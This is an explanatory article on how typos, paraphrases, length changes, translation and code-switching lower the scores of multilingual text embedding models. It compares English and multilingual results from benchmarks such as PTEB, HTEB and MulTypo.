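# Sensitivity of multilingual embedding models to perturbed text: what English-only tests overstate and understate

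## Embedding models, perturbations and the measurement of a loss in score

A text embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding, so that texts close in meaning get vectors close together. Software can then compare meanings by arithmetic. Google runs its search engine on text embeddings, according to Hugging Face's *MTEB*, and other programs use them to group documents or as input to classifiers. A multilingual embedding model produces embeddings for text in many languages.

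People misspell, reword, abbreviate and mix languages when they type. Robustness tests imitate this by changing the input in ways that should not matter, then measure how much worse the model does. Most of these tests use English text, so it is unclear how far the results hold for someone who writes in Hindi or Swahili. Researchers disagree even on whether English-only tests overstate or understate how sensitive models are in other languages.

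### From two texts to one number

Real embeddings are long. Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022), in *MTEB*, tested models whose vectors took up between 1.2 and 16.4 kilobytes, or roughly 300 to 4,100 numbers at four bytes each. The usual way to compare two of them is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

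The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the result depend only on their directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

A two-dimensional example shows how rewording a query without changing its meaning can harm retrieval. Suppose a user searches for "A man is playing a guitar", and the collection holds one relevant text ("A man is singing and playing a guitar") and one irrelevant text ("Someone is strumming a banjo"). A second user means the same thing but types "Someone is strumming a guitar". The vectors below are invented, and all have length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

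| Query | Relevant text (0.96, 0.28) | Irrelevant text (0.28, 0.96) |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording (0.80, 0.60) | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| New wording (0.60, 0.80) | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The new wording shares its opening with the banjo sentence, and here that is enough to make the banjo text rank first, even though the two queries are still very close, with a cosine of 0.96. If the collection had held no banjo text, the same movement would not have lowered the score. How far a vector moves is therefore a separate quantity from how much the score falls, which depends on what other texts are nearby.

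### How translations end up close together

An embedding model has to be trained to place a German sentence near its English equivalent, and this usually requires parallel data, meaning the same sentences in two or more languages. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation*, used a good English model, the teacher, to train a second model, the student, on pairs of translations. Training minimises the squared distance from the teacher's vector for the English sentence to each of the student's vectors, one for the English sentence and one for its translation. This moves the student's vector for "Ein Mann spielt Gitarre" towards the teacher's vector for "A man is playing a guitar".

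The other common method is contrastive: it pulls true translation pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual SONAR*, use a loss which, without their refinements, has this form for a single pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\tau\cos(x,y)}}{e^{\tau\cos(x,y)} + \sum_n e^{\tau\cos(x,y_n)}}$$

Here $x$ is the vector of a sentence, $y$ that of its translation, the $y_n$ are vectors of other sentences in the same training batch, and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. The loss shrinks when the true pair becomes more similar or the false pairs become less similar. Janeiro and colleagues later add false candidates that differ from the right sentence by only a word or two, such as a "not" or a changed number. That addition matters for robustness. A model that mapped every text to the same point would be perfectly robust but useless, so a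 useful model's vectors have to change little under some small edits and a lot under others.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) notes that contrastive training on parallel data remains standard in leading multilingual models. Models differ in how much weight they give it. Janeiro and colleagues distinguish models built around aligning translations from general-purpose multilingual models, for which alignment is one training task among many. A model that covers a language therefore may not place that language's sentences close to their English translations.

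### Tasks, metrics and the two main benchmarks

Testers do not usually score the vectors themselves. They score a task that someone performs with the vectors. Four tasks and their metrics come up again and again:

| Task | What the tester does with the vectors | Main metric |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic textual similarity | Computes the cosine for each pair of sentences and compares it with human ratings | Spearman correlation |
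| Retrieval | Ranks documents by their cosine with a query | nDCG@10 |
| Clustering | Groups the texts by k-means, with as many groups as there are true labels | V-measure |
| Classification | Trains a simple classifier on the vectors of labelled texts, then tests it on new ones | Accuracy |

Spearman correlation compares two rank orders. If a perturbation lowers every cosine in the test set by 0.1, the order stays the same and so does the score. nDCG@10 covers the first ten results and gives a relevant document less credit the lower it ranks. It divides the credit at rank $i$ by $\log_2(i+1)$, then divides the total by the best possible total. In the guitar example, the one relevant text drops from first to second place, so the score falls from 100 to $100/\log_2 3$, about 63. V-measure measures how consistently each group holds only one label and each label stays in one group. Accuracy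 is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly.

Tables report all four scores as numbers up to 100, but a point on one is not equivalent to a point on another, so an average over tasks combines points of different kinds. Success on one task also does not guarantee success on the rest. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that similarity scores are a poor guide to other uses.

They built the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) for that reason. Its first version had 58 datasets for eight kinds of task: the four above plus matching translations (bitext mining), classifying pairs, reranking and scoring summaries. It covered 112 languages, but only 10 of the datasets were multilingual. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) extended it to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages, or over 1,000 languages counting bitext mining. English still has far more of those tasks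 than any other language. *MMTEB* also provides smaller sets drawn from this collection for everyday use, including a multilingual one of 132 tasks and a new English one of 41. Second versions of both the English and the multilingual benchmark are now in use, for instance in *BidirLM* (2026).

### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a change to the input that should leave the correct answer as it was. The guitar sentence can go through the main kinds in turn:

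| Perturbation | Result |
|---|---|
| None | A man is playing a guitar. |
| Character noise | A man is playing a gutiar. |
| Paraphrase | Someone is strumming a guitar. |
| Change of length | Man plays guitar. |
| Translation | Ein Mann spielt Gitarre. |
| Code-switching | A man is playing una guitarra. |

Character noise mostly means typos. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) use each language's keyboard layout to generate four kinds of typo (a replaced, inserted, missing or transposed character). They swap two letters only if different hands type them, as with the "i" and "t" above. Like much of the evidence on typos, their tests cover generative language models rather than embedding models.

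Testers now tend to use a language model to write paraphrases. *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) generates new ones each time the test is run, so that no embedding model can have seen the wording in training. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) adds changes of style, length and language, and is the source of the paraphrase, the short version and the German translation in the table. To study code-switching, the mixing of two languages within one text, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) rewrote English search queries by hand with Chinese or Japanese mixed in and left the documents unchanged, in *Code-Switching Information Retrieval*.

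Perturbation tests assume that changing the text leaves the correct answer unchanged, and testers can check this assumption. For their 2026 benchmark, Frank and Afli asked people to rate the similarity of 50 sentence pairs before and after paraphrasing, on a scale from 0 to 5. The mean rating barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.28, but the ratings for 12% of the pairs changed by more than a point. Some apparent model failures may therefore be changes in the correct answer.

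The amount of text altered also matters. For clustering, Zeng and colleagues mixed languages in only 10% of the document text, while for similarity they altered one sentence of every pair. A figure for "sensitivity to code-switching" means little without knowing how much of the text was altered.

### Drop and relative drop

Write $S_0$ for the score on the original text and $S_1$ for the score on the perturbed text. Then

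$$\text{drop} = S_0 - S_1, \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{S_0 - S_1}{S_0}$$

The drop is in percentage points, and the relative drop is a share of the original score. Sensitivity here means the size of the drop that a perturbation causes, and a robust model is one with low sensitivity.

The two formulas can disagree about which model is more robust. Take two invented models:

| Model | Original | Perturbed | Drop | Relative drop |
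|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72 | 8 points | 10% |
| B | 40 | 35 | 5 points | 12.5% |

B loses fewer points, but A keeps a larger share of its original score. The same happens with real models. On the three English–Chinese retrieval sets that Zeng and colleagues score with nDCG@10, bge-m3's average falls from 57.02 to 53.86, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B's falls from 89.89 to 85.72. Bge-m3 loses fewer points (3.16 against 4.17), but Qwen3-Embedding-8B loses a smaller share of its score (4.6% against 5.5%).

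Neither formula is correct in general. The drop in points is easier to interpret for someone who needs a fixed level of quality, and the relative drop makes more sense when the starting scores are far apart. However, the relative drop can be misleading when the starting score is near zero or negative. Zeng and colleagues' fourth dataset tests whether models follow instructions, using a metric that can go negative, and e5-large-v2 falls from −0.99 to −4.97 on it. The formula gives a relative drop of about −400%, which would count this loss as a large gain.

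Scores can rise after perturbation, which makes the drop negative. In Frank and Afli's PTEB, one small model went from 67.7 to 73.7 on a similarity dataset after paraphrasing. The drop also varies from run to run, because each run produces new paraphrases. On a biomedical dataset, another model lost an average of 3.2 points over six runs, with a standard deviation of 2.2. We could conclude very little from a difference of a point or two between languages measured once on a dataset like that.

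### Low scores and large drops

A model that loses little when text is perturbed can still score lower on that text than a model that loses more. In Frank and Afli's HTEB, Llama-Nemotron-8B scored 72.5 on an English similarity dataset and 71.3 after the rewritings, while Jina-Embeddings-v5-Small went from 94.8 to 83.6. The Jina model lost about nine times as much but still finished 12 points ahead. It is the better choice for results on messy text, although it is by definition the less robust of the two. A very low starting score also limits how much a model can lose, which is called a floor effect. Enevoldsen and colleagues report a score of 3.7 for an English-only model, all-mpnet-base, on bitext mining in the languages of India, so it cannot lose more than 3.7 points there.

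The term cross-lingual degradation has two senses. A model can do worse when all the text is in another language, such as Spanish, or when it has to compare a Spanish text with an English one. Reimers and Gurevych fine-tuned a language model, pretrained on many languages, on English similarity data only. It scored 78.2 on English pairs and 83.1 on Spanish pairs, so there was no degradation in the first sense. On pairs with one English and one Spanish sentence, it scored 54.7. The model had placed the Spanish sentences sensibly relative to each other but had not aligned them with the English ones. After training on parallel data, the same kind of network scored 83.5 on the Spanish pairs and 79.7 on the mixed ones, which suggests that most of the gap came from the training and not from the test sentences.

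Both senses concern clean text, so neither figure measures how well the model handles a typo or a paraphrase in Spanish. Translation complicates this distinction because a tester can also use it as a perturbation. The drop in score is of the first sense if both sentences of a pair are translated into the same new language, and of the second if they are translated into two different languages, which also makes the task a different and harder one.

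### Carrying an English estimate over to another language

Suppose a team measures an 8-point drop in score under paraphrase in English and plans to deploy the model in Hindi. The English test overstates sensitivity if the Hindi drop is smaller than 8 points and understates it if the Hindi drop is larger. If $D$ is the drop, the error is $D_{\text{English}} - D_{\text{Hindi}}$, which is positive for overstatement and negative for understatement. The English figure may be exactly right for English, but applying it to other languages can overstate sensitivity for one and understate it for another.

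A team that trusts an overstated loss in score may reject a usable model or pay for spelling correction it does not need. If the loss is understated, users will find the problem before the team does.

The choice of formula can also determine whether an English-only test overstates or understates sensitivity in another language. If the table of invented models instead showed one model in English (row A) and Hindi (row B), the English test would overstate its sensitivity in Hindi when measured in points (8 against 5) but understate it when measured by relative drop (10% against 12.5%). Original scores are often lower outside English, so two researchers could draw opposite conclusions from the same results without either making an error. Unless relative drop is specified, "overstate" and "understate" refer here to points.

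## The view that English tests overstate sensitivity

Most of the evidence for this view comes from PTEB and HTEB, two benchmarks by Frank and Afli. In PTEB, paraphrasing lowered embedding models' scores by an average of 2.72 points on English data and 1.21 points on multilingual data. HTEB adds seven more kinds of rewriting, and its average drops were 8.41 points on English data and 2.04 points on multilingual data. A team that used HTEB's English figure to plan a multilingual product would expect about four times the drop measured on multilingual text.

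### How PTEB works

PTEB is only a fair test if its paraphrases keep the meaning of the original texts, and paying people to check thousands of them would be expensive. Frank and Afli got around this with nine English similarity datasets that already come with human ratings. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They picked a judge. Three open-weight language models rated how close in meaning the sentences of each pair were, and the model whose ratings correlated best with the human ones got the job.
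2. They picked a paraphraser. The same three models reworded the sentences, and the judge rated each result against the original on a scale from 0 to 5. They also recorded the time per text and the edit distance (roughly, the share of words that changed), because a paraphrase that changes almost nothing tests almost nothing.
3. They ran the test. The paraphraser reworded the benchmark's texts, an embedding model turned them into vectors, and the usual metric for the task gave the score. For retrieval they reworded only the queries. They did all this six times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

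| Language model | Correlation with human ratings, as judge | Rated similarity of its paraphrases | Edit distance | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma3-27b | 83.18 | 4.26 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.02 | 4.44 | 0.55 | 1.24 |
| qwen3-32b | 80.89 | 4.39 | 0.63 | 5.35 |

Frank and Afli chose Gemma both to write the paraphrases and to grade them. Its paraphrases were slightly less faithful than those of the other models, but they changed far more words and took much less time to produce. Because Gemma had graded its own work, Frank and Afli had three other language models grade the same paraphrases, and their average ratings ranged from 4.22 to 4.68. The wording of the paraphrasing instruction also had little effect, as three alternative versions changed one embedding model's English similarity score by less than a point. Both choices were based on English data, so they don't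 show how good Gemma's paraphrases are in other languages, such as Hausa.

The full test has 20 datasets in 25 languages. Fifteen datasets are in English and six are multilingual or in another language, with STS17 counted in both groups. (The abstract in Frank and Afli's conference record gives an earlier scope of 3 multilingual datasets and 10 languages.) The test uses five embedding models on the English datasets and four on the multilingual ones.

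### What paraphrasing costs, task by task

| Task | Drop on English data | Drop on multilingual data |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 5.79 | 3.24 |
| Semantic textual similarity | 3.89 | 2.67 |
| Summarisation | 3.58 | no dataset |
| Clustering | 3.09 | 1.26 |
| Retrieval | 1.30 | 0.40 |
| Reranking | 1.16 | −0.50 |
| Pair classification | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Average | 2.72 | 1.21 |

The English drop is larger for every task with both English and multilingual data. Leaving out summarisation, which has no multilingual dataset, only lowers the English average to about 2.6, so the different mix of tasks does not explain the gap.

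Classification loses the most in both columns. Frank and Afli suspect that classifiers depend on particular keywords, which a paraphrase removes. For example, a bank's classifier could easily file a message containing "exchange rate" but have more trouble with one that says "what I get for my euros".

The rows are not fully comparable, however, because their datasets differ. The reranking row compares English questions about the Ubuntu operating system with Russian questions, and the candidate texts average 9 words in English and 63 in Russian. Paraphrasing generally seems to hurt scores less when texts are long, and on STS22, an English similarity dataset whose texts average 461 words, scores rose by half a point. Some of the Russian dataset's advantage may therefore come from text length rather than language.

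The two columns also average over different models. Only Qwen3-Embedding-8B and the much smaller EmbeddingGemma-300m were tested on both English and multilingual data. Qwen3 lost 3.58 points on English data and 0.88 on multilingual data, which fits the overstatement view. EmbeddingGemma showed the opposite pattern, losing 0.15 points on English data and 1.61 on multilingual data. When only these two models are averaged, the gap between English and multilingual data shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.6.

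EmbeddingGemma is an odd case, though, because its English average started at 49, compared with 62 to 70 for the other four models, and its scores rose with paraphrasing on four of the seven English tasks. On STS17, the only dataset tested in both English and multilingual versions, both models lost more in English. Qwen3 lost 3.59 points in English and 3.11 in the multilingual version, while EmbeddingGemma lost 7.33 and 2.15. PTEB alone therefore gives the view moderate support. The pattern across tasks is consistent, but only two models were tested in both settings, and their overall results conflict.

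### HTEB's eight rewritings

Frank and Afli group HTEB's eight rewritings into three axes:

| Axis | Rewriting | What the language model does to a text |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical/Stylistic | Paraphrasing | Rewords it |
| | Backtranslation | Translates it into another language and back |
| | Style change | Makes casual text formal and formal text casual |
| Length | Expansion | Adds detail and context |
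| | Summarisation | Shortens it |
| | Summarised expansion | Expands it, then summarises the result |
| Language | Translation | Translates the whole dataset into one language |
| | Cross-translation | Picks a target language separately for each text |

Some of these rewritings change a text far more than a paraphrase does. The English test texts average 23.5 words, which expansion increases to about 102 and summarisation reduces to about 9. The two translation rewritings use Spanish, French, German, Turkish and Arabic as target languages.

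Gemma-3-27b again rewrites the texts. Frank and Afli chose it from 16 candidates because it had the lowest error rate, 3.0%. Errors included texts returned unchanged or in the wrong language.

The tests use 19 English and 13 multilingual datasets, covering 42 languages in all. Of the 16 embedding models, 11 were tested on the English datasets and nine on the multilingual ones, including four tested on both. Each test ran three times. As in PTEB, only the queries change in retrieval and reranking, while the documents stay the same.

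The overall score is the equally weighted average of the three axes. The Language axis has only two rewritings, so each counts for a sixth of the total, while each of the other six counts for a ninth. A model that performs poorly on translation will therefore look less robust overall than it would under a plain average of the eight rewritings.

### A larger gap, and the four models on both sides of it

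Average scores fell by 8.41 points on the English datasets (from 69.73 to 61.32) and by 2.04 points on the multilingual ones (from 61.56 to 59.52). On the Lexical/Stylistic axis, English scores fell by 4.07 points and multilingual scores by 2.42. On the Length axis, they fell by 5.04 and 2.92 points. Most of the remaining gap comes from the Language axis, where translation affects English tests quite differently from multilingual ones.

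The English drop does not depend much on the use of Gemma to rewrite the text. Frank and Afli repeated the English tests for three embedding models using Qwen3-8B instead, and the average drop was 6.82 points, compared with 7.89 with Gemma.

It does depend on which embedding models are in the average. Six of the eleven models in the English tests are English-only, and these lost 11.0 points on average. The other five lost 5.3. A team choosing a model for a multilingual product would not consider the English-only ones, so the 8.41 figure exaggerates the contrast that matters to it. The four models that took both sets of tests give a fairer comparison:

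| Model | Drop on English data (points) | Drop on multilingual data (points) | Relative drop, English | Relative drop, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jina-Embeddings-v5-Small | 5.00 | 1.53 | 6.99% | 2.39% |
| F2LLM-v2-4B | 5.30 | 2.32 | 7.25% | 3.41% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 4.32 | −0.07 | 6.83% | −0.12% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 5.49 | 2.26 | 7.55% | 3.51% |
| Average | 5.03 | 1.51 | 7.16% | 2.30% |

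These four models lose 5.0 points on English data and 1.5 on multilingual data. Each model loses more on English, and the English drop is about three times as large both in points and in relative terms.

If we leave out the Language axis and average only the Lexical/Stylistic and Length axes, the same four models still lose more on English data (about 4.4 points) than on multilingual data (2.3 points). This factor of about two, rather than the factor of four in the headline figures, is probably the best single estimate of how far HTEB's English tests overstate sensitivity to ordinary rewording and changes of length. The English and multilingual datasets still differ, and Frank and Afli say that they have not isolated language as the cause. A German version of one English dataset partly addresses this problem.

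### Gains and losses that cancel

A small average drop can come from small changes everywhere or from large gains and losses that partly cancel out. Frank and Afli's significance tests suggest that the multilingual figure partly reflects such cancellation. For each rewriting, they computed the average change on every dataset, then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and compares the gains with the losses. All eight rewritings lowered scores significantly on English data, but only three shifted scores significantly in one direction on multilingual data.

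The other five rewritings could still have an effect that the test missed. With 13 datasets instead of 19, the multilingual test has less power to detect a shift. More importantly, this kind of test looks for a shift in one direction, so it will find none if a rewriting raises scores on half the datasets and lowers them on the other half. Frank and Afli also measured the size of the change regardless of direction, and found a median of 1.2 to 3.6 points on multilingual data, depending on the rewriting, and 1.9 to 18.9 points on English data.

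Llama-Nemotron-8B shows how this happens. Its multilingual average rose by 0.07 points under HTEB, which looks like perfect robustness. Here are six of its 13 datasets:

| Dataset | Original | Rewritten | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish retrieval (TwitterHjerne) | 48.19 | 53.67 | +5.48 |
| Arabic reranking (NamaaMrTydi) | 64.47 | 68.95 | +4.48 |
| Similarity between English and Indian languages (IndicCrosslingualSTS) | 27.52 | 31.25 | +3.73 |
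| Similarity in several languages (STS17) | 77.42 | 74.45 | −2.97 |
| Japanese reranking (VoyageMMarco) | 55.81 | 52.29 | −3.52 |
| Korean retrieval (Ko-StrategyQA) | 80.87 | 73.40 | −7.47 |

Across the 13 datasets, the model gained on six and lost on seven, and the average size of the change was 2.9 points. A company that runs a Korean search engine on this model does not benefit from the gains in Danish. It would do better to plan for the model's English drop of 4.3 points than for its multilingual average of zero, though even the English figure would understate the drop in Korean.

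Gains and losses on different axes can also cancel out. Paraphrase-Multilingual-MPNet changed by only −0.02 points overall because it lost 1.17 points on the Lexical/Stylistic axis and 2.12 on the Length axis but gained 3.23 on the Language axis. Someone who expects paraphrased queries but no translated ones should expect this model's score to drop.

The claim that English tests overstate sensitivity holds for averages over many datasets, but it is much weaker as a prediction about any one language or task. For example, F2LLM-v2-4B lost an average of 5.3 points on the English datasets and 2.3 on the multilingual ones, but it lost 13.1 on the multilingual dataset that compares English with Indian languages.

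### Familiar wording and overfitting to MTEB

Frank and Afli suggest that rewriting lowers scores more in English because embedding models rely on shortcuts in the wording of the test texts. Suppose the task is to find duplicate questions on a forum, and most of the true duplicates share several words. A model can score well by treating shared words as a sign of shared meaning. Once a paraphraser replaces those words, only the meaning is left to match, and the score falls.

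Frank and Afli add that models, particularly the high-scoring ones, may have overfitted to MTEB. This can happen if test items end up in the training data, or if developers concentrate their training on the kinds of text that the benchmark covers. Either would plausibly affect English most, since most of MTEB's original datasets are in English and developers have had years to tune their models on them. Frank and Afli do not claim that any particular model is more overfitted than another.

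Some of PTEB's results fit this account. On English datasets where models started at 80 or above, scores often fell by 3 to 6 points. The two models with the highest English averages lost the most (3.6 and 3.7 points), the next two lost about 3 points, and the weakest lost almost nothing. On multilingual data, however, the best of the four models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, lost the least, and the weakest, EmbeddingGemma, lost the most. One would expect this difference if high English scores came partly from tuning on English tests. But with only five models in the English comparison and four in the multilingual one, it could easily be chance.

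Larger models do not seem to be less sensitive to rewriting. The Qwen3 embedding models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters lost 4.2, 5.5 and 5.0 points on PTEB's English similarity datasets. In HTEB's tests of three model families on English data, larger models scored higher before and after rewriting, but the drop was about the same across sizes, except on the Language axis. This suggests that dependence on wording is not just a weakness of small models.

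Outside evidence also supports both parts of the explanation. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that dense retrievers, which are embedding models used for search, favour exact matches. In one of 60 failed searches examined in the paper, "esteban gomez" did not match "estevao gomez". On overfitting, *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) found that the top models on the older English leaderboard had reached their scores by training on benchmark tasks, and that lower-ranked models might generalise better. Hugging Face has since launched RTEB, a retrieval benchmark that keeps some of its datasets private. According to InfoQ (2025), the datasets are private because models that have trained indirectly on test data often do well on public benchmarks but fall short in production.

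The overstatement view depends on overfitting being worse in English, and none of this shows that it is. Models can overfit to multilingual tests too. *Arctic-Embed 2.0* (2024) compared models on MIRACL, a multilingual retrieval benchmark built from Wikipedia whose training set many developers use, and on CLEF, a collection of news texts with no training set. BGE-M3 and two other multilingual models excelled on MIRACL but did notably worse than the Arctic-Embed models on CLEF. BGE-M3 is also one of the nine models in HTEB's multilingual tests, which don't include MIRACL. HTEB's small multilingual drops may therefore partly reflect which multilingual tests Frank and Afli included.

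A drop after paraphrasing does not prove memorisation either. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested generative language models, not embedding models. The models sometimes answered the original question correctly and failed on a paraphrase, but in many other cases they did the reverse, which a model that had merely memorised the test would not do. The paper concludes that sensitivity to wording can look like contamination.

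This objection is only partly convincing, because changes in both directions should roughly cancel in an average, yet HTEB's English averages fall under all eight rewritings. The models' familiarity with the original wording would explain this consistent drop, but so would rewritings that make the text slightly less precise, since random movement of the vectors worsens a good ranking more often than it improves one. English rankings also start out better on average, so they have more room to get worse. Checking whether scores drop more on datasets the models were trained on would help separate these explanations.

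### The check on known training overlap

Frank and Afli ran a version of that test in HTEB, using records that MTEB's maintainers keep for each model. Chung and colleagues ask developers to disclose the datasets they trained on, and compute a zero-shot score from the answers:

$$z = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of datasets in the benchmark and $n_{\text{train}}$ is how many of them the model trained on. E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, one of HTEB's English test models, scores 95% on the second English version of MTEB, so its developers are known to have used about 5% of the datasets. Training on a dataset usually means using its official training portion, which comes from the same source as the test items but does not contain them.

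For HTEB, Frank and Afli used the same records to sort pairings of models and datasets by whether the model had trained on the dataset. They left out the pairings where they couldn't tell from the records (19 of 209 English pairings and 13 of 117 multilingual ones).

| Pairings | Number | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| English, no known overlap | 157 | 8.84 |
| English, known overlap | 33 | 8.35 |
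| Multilingual, no known overlap | 103 | 2.10 |

On this evidence, known overlap between training and test data explains none of the gap between English and multilingual data. It was a plausible explanation because it affects 17% of the English pairings with usable records and only one of the 104 multilingual ones. But if training on a dataset made a model depend on its wording, the drop should be larger where there is overlap, and it was half a point smaller. Removing the pairings with known overlap also doesn't narrow the gap, which is 6.74 points without them and 6.37 over all pairings.

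The comparison between 8.84 and 8.35 is rough, though, because the two groups contain different models and datasets, and average English drops ranged from 4.3 points for one model to 13.3 for another. If the models with known overlap tend to be the recent multilingual ones, which handle translated text well, their robustness on the Language axis could hide a real effect of overlap on paraphrases. A better test would compare drops within each model and use only the rewritings that stay in English.

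The records have gaps as well. Chung and colleagues call their score a coarse estimate, and it depends entirely on what developers disclose. *MVEB* (2026), a video embedding benchmark that uses the same kind of records, points out that a model with undisclosed training data would by default appear as 100% zero-shot. It marks such models as unknown instead, and HTEB's check has a similar category. Neither approach detects an incomplete list of training data. The records also don't show whether a model was trained on data closely related to a test set, or whether its developers, without training on a benchmark, kept the version that scored best on it.

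The largest gap in lists of training datasets is pretraining. Many recent embedding models are first pretrained on huge amounts of public web text, which can include test questions posted online. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for retrieval models, warns that disclosure of training data cannot rule this out even in principle. Any of the 157 English pairings "without known overlap" may therefore involve a model whose pretraining data included the test texts. For this to explain the difference between English and multilingual results, English test texts would have to appear in pretraining data more often than multilingual ones. That is plausible given how much of the web is in English, but lists of training datasets cannot confirm it.

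## The view that English tests understate sensitivity

Models are trained on far more English than Hindi or Ukrainian, so one would expect them to handle typos better in English than in Hindi. If so, English tests understate sensitivity in Hindi, although HTEB's averages suggest the opposite. The main evidence on typos comes from generative language models. Tests of embedding models cover synonyms, mixed languages and scanned pages, but few allow a direct comparison with English.

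### How an error changes the pieces of a word

Before either kind of model processes a text, a tokeniser splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a vector for each piece. The tokeniser usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into several pieces. The vocabulary reflects how often words occur in the training text, so languages with little of that text tend to have more pieces per word, and the model has seen each of those pieces less often.

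Michail, Opitz and colleagues (2025), in *Cheap Character Noise for OCR-Robust Multilingual Embeddings*, give real examples of how errors change the pieces into which a tokeniser splits text. They turned German and French sentences into page images, converted the images back into text with optical character recognition (OCR) software, and compared the pieces before and after. The pieces come from the XLM-RoBERTa tokeniser, which both of their embedding models use.

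| Word | Pieces | Misread as | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europa (German) | Europa | Curopa | Cu, ropa |
| historischen (German, "historical") | historische, n | bistorisehen | bis, tori, sehen |
| Staatssozialismus (German, "state socialism") | Staats, sozial, ismus | Staatssozialiısmus | Staats, soziali, ı, s, mus |
| leçon (French, "lesson") | le, çon | lecon | le, con |

German has plenty of training text, and "Europa" has its own piece, as a common English word would. One wrong letter replaces that piece with two fragments. The misreading of "historischen" is worse because two of its new pieces are real German words with unrelated meanings ("until" and "to see").

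In a less well-covered language, a tokeniser can split even a correctly spelled word into fragments. Mudryi and Laba (2025), in *From Benchmark to Better Embeddings*, found that a tokeniser cut the Ukrainian word "ровер", a less common term for a bicycle, into "ро" and "вер". The embedding model they tested then gave "вер" hardly any weight when matching a caption to a picture. A typo in such a word damages fragments that the model already handles badly.

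However, fragmentation could also limit the damage to a word. "Europa" is a single piece, so a typo changes all of it, while the error later in "Staatssozialismus" leaves "Staats" intact and the lost cedilla in "leçon" leaves "le" intact. If most words in a language are split into four or five pieces, one typo may change a smaller share of a word's pieces than it would in English. We therefore can't tell from the tokeniser examples alone which language is affected more.

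They do identify a plausible cause of the losses, and an older experiment on English clinical text supports it. *CharacterBERT* (2020) compares BERT, a language model that uses subword pieces, with a version that builds each word's vector from its characters. On clean text the two were less than 1 point apart. When 40% of the words in the test set were misspelled, the character-based version led by about 5 points. Both models lost accuracy, so subword splitting accounts for only part of the drop. Both were also fine-tuned for classification and are not embedding models.

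The other explanation is that English web text contains many typos, so a model trained on it has been exposed to common misspellings in the same contexts as the correct words. Zhao and colleagues have some indirect evidence that this helps. They gave a small Gemma model school maths problems in English, German, French and Hindi, with four typos for every ten words. It scored 42.7 when the typos imitated keyboard slips and 26.0 when they were random. The researchers suggest that models have already been trained on text containing the realistic kind. If so, a language with less text provides fewer such errors to learn from. But they did not count typos in any training data, and the difference was small on some of the other tasks.

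### MulTypo: keyboard typos in 12 languages

Zhao and colleagues, whose study appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, make typos with an algorithm called MulTypo. The tester chooses a typo rate, where 10% means one typo for every ten words. MulTypo picks each word with probability proportional to the square root of its length, so a 16-letter word is twice as likely to get a typo as a four-letter one. After each typo, it halves that word's chance of getting another.

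Within the word, the algorithm never changes the first letter, and it favours letters towards the end. Of the four kinds of typo, insertions have a probability of 15.25% and the others 28.25% each. A replacement letter comes from the key immediately to the left or right of the original on that language's keyboard. The algorithm leaves numbers alone, whether in digits or words, because altering them would change the correct answer to a maths problem.

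At least 15 people per language judged whether the errors looked like natural typos. In English, they accepted an average of 10.0 of 15 MulTypo sentences, compared with 4.8 of 15 sentences with random errors. In Arabic, the averages were 6.0 for MulTypo and 6.6 for random errors, so MulTypo's Arabic typos were no more realistic than random ones. Since random errors reduced the models' performance more, a larger drop in Arabic may be partly due to less realistic typos.

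The main tests cover 12 languages and 18 generative models. The models come from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, in three sizes each, with and without instruction tuning. The five tasks are inference between two sentences, reading comprehension, exam questions, school maths and translation. Zhao and colleagues give averages for the eight languages that appear in at least three of the datasets. The table shows relative drops at a 10% typo rate, and negative figures are gains.

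| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 5 |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% | 5 |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% | 5 |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% | 5 |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 5 |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% | 4 |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% | 4 |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% | 3 |

The Gemma and OLMo columns fit the view that English tests understate sensitivity well. English has the best figure in both. A team that relied on Gemma's English result would expect typos to do no harm, but Russian, Bengali, Arabic and Hindi lose about a tenth of their score. The exposure explanation also predicts OLMo's pattern, because OLMo's training text is mostly English.

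Zhao and colleagues conclude that English is consistently the most robust language, but their Qwen results contradict this. French, German, Russian and Arabic all have smaller relative drops than English, although Arabic's is smaller by only a tenth of a percentage point. Qwen's English score falls by 3.5 points, compared with an average of 3.3 points in the other seven languages. Its English test understates the drop in points only for Hindi (4.1) and Bengali (6.7), and overstates it for the other five.

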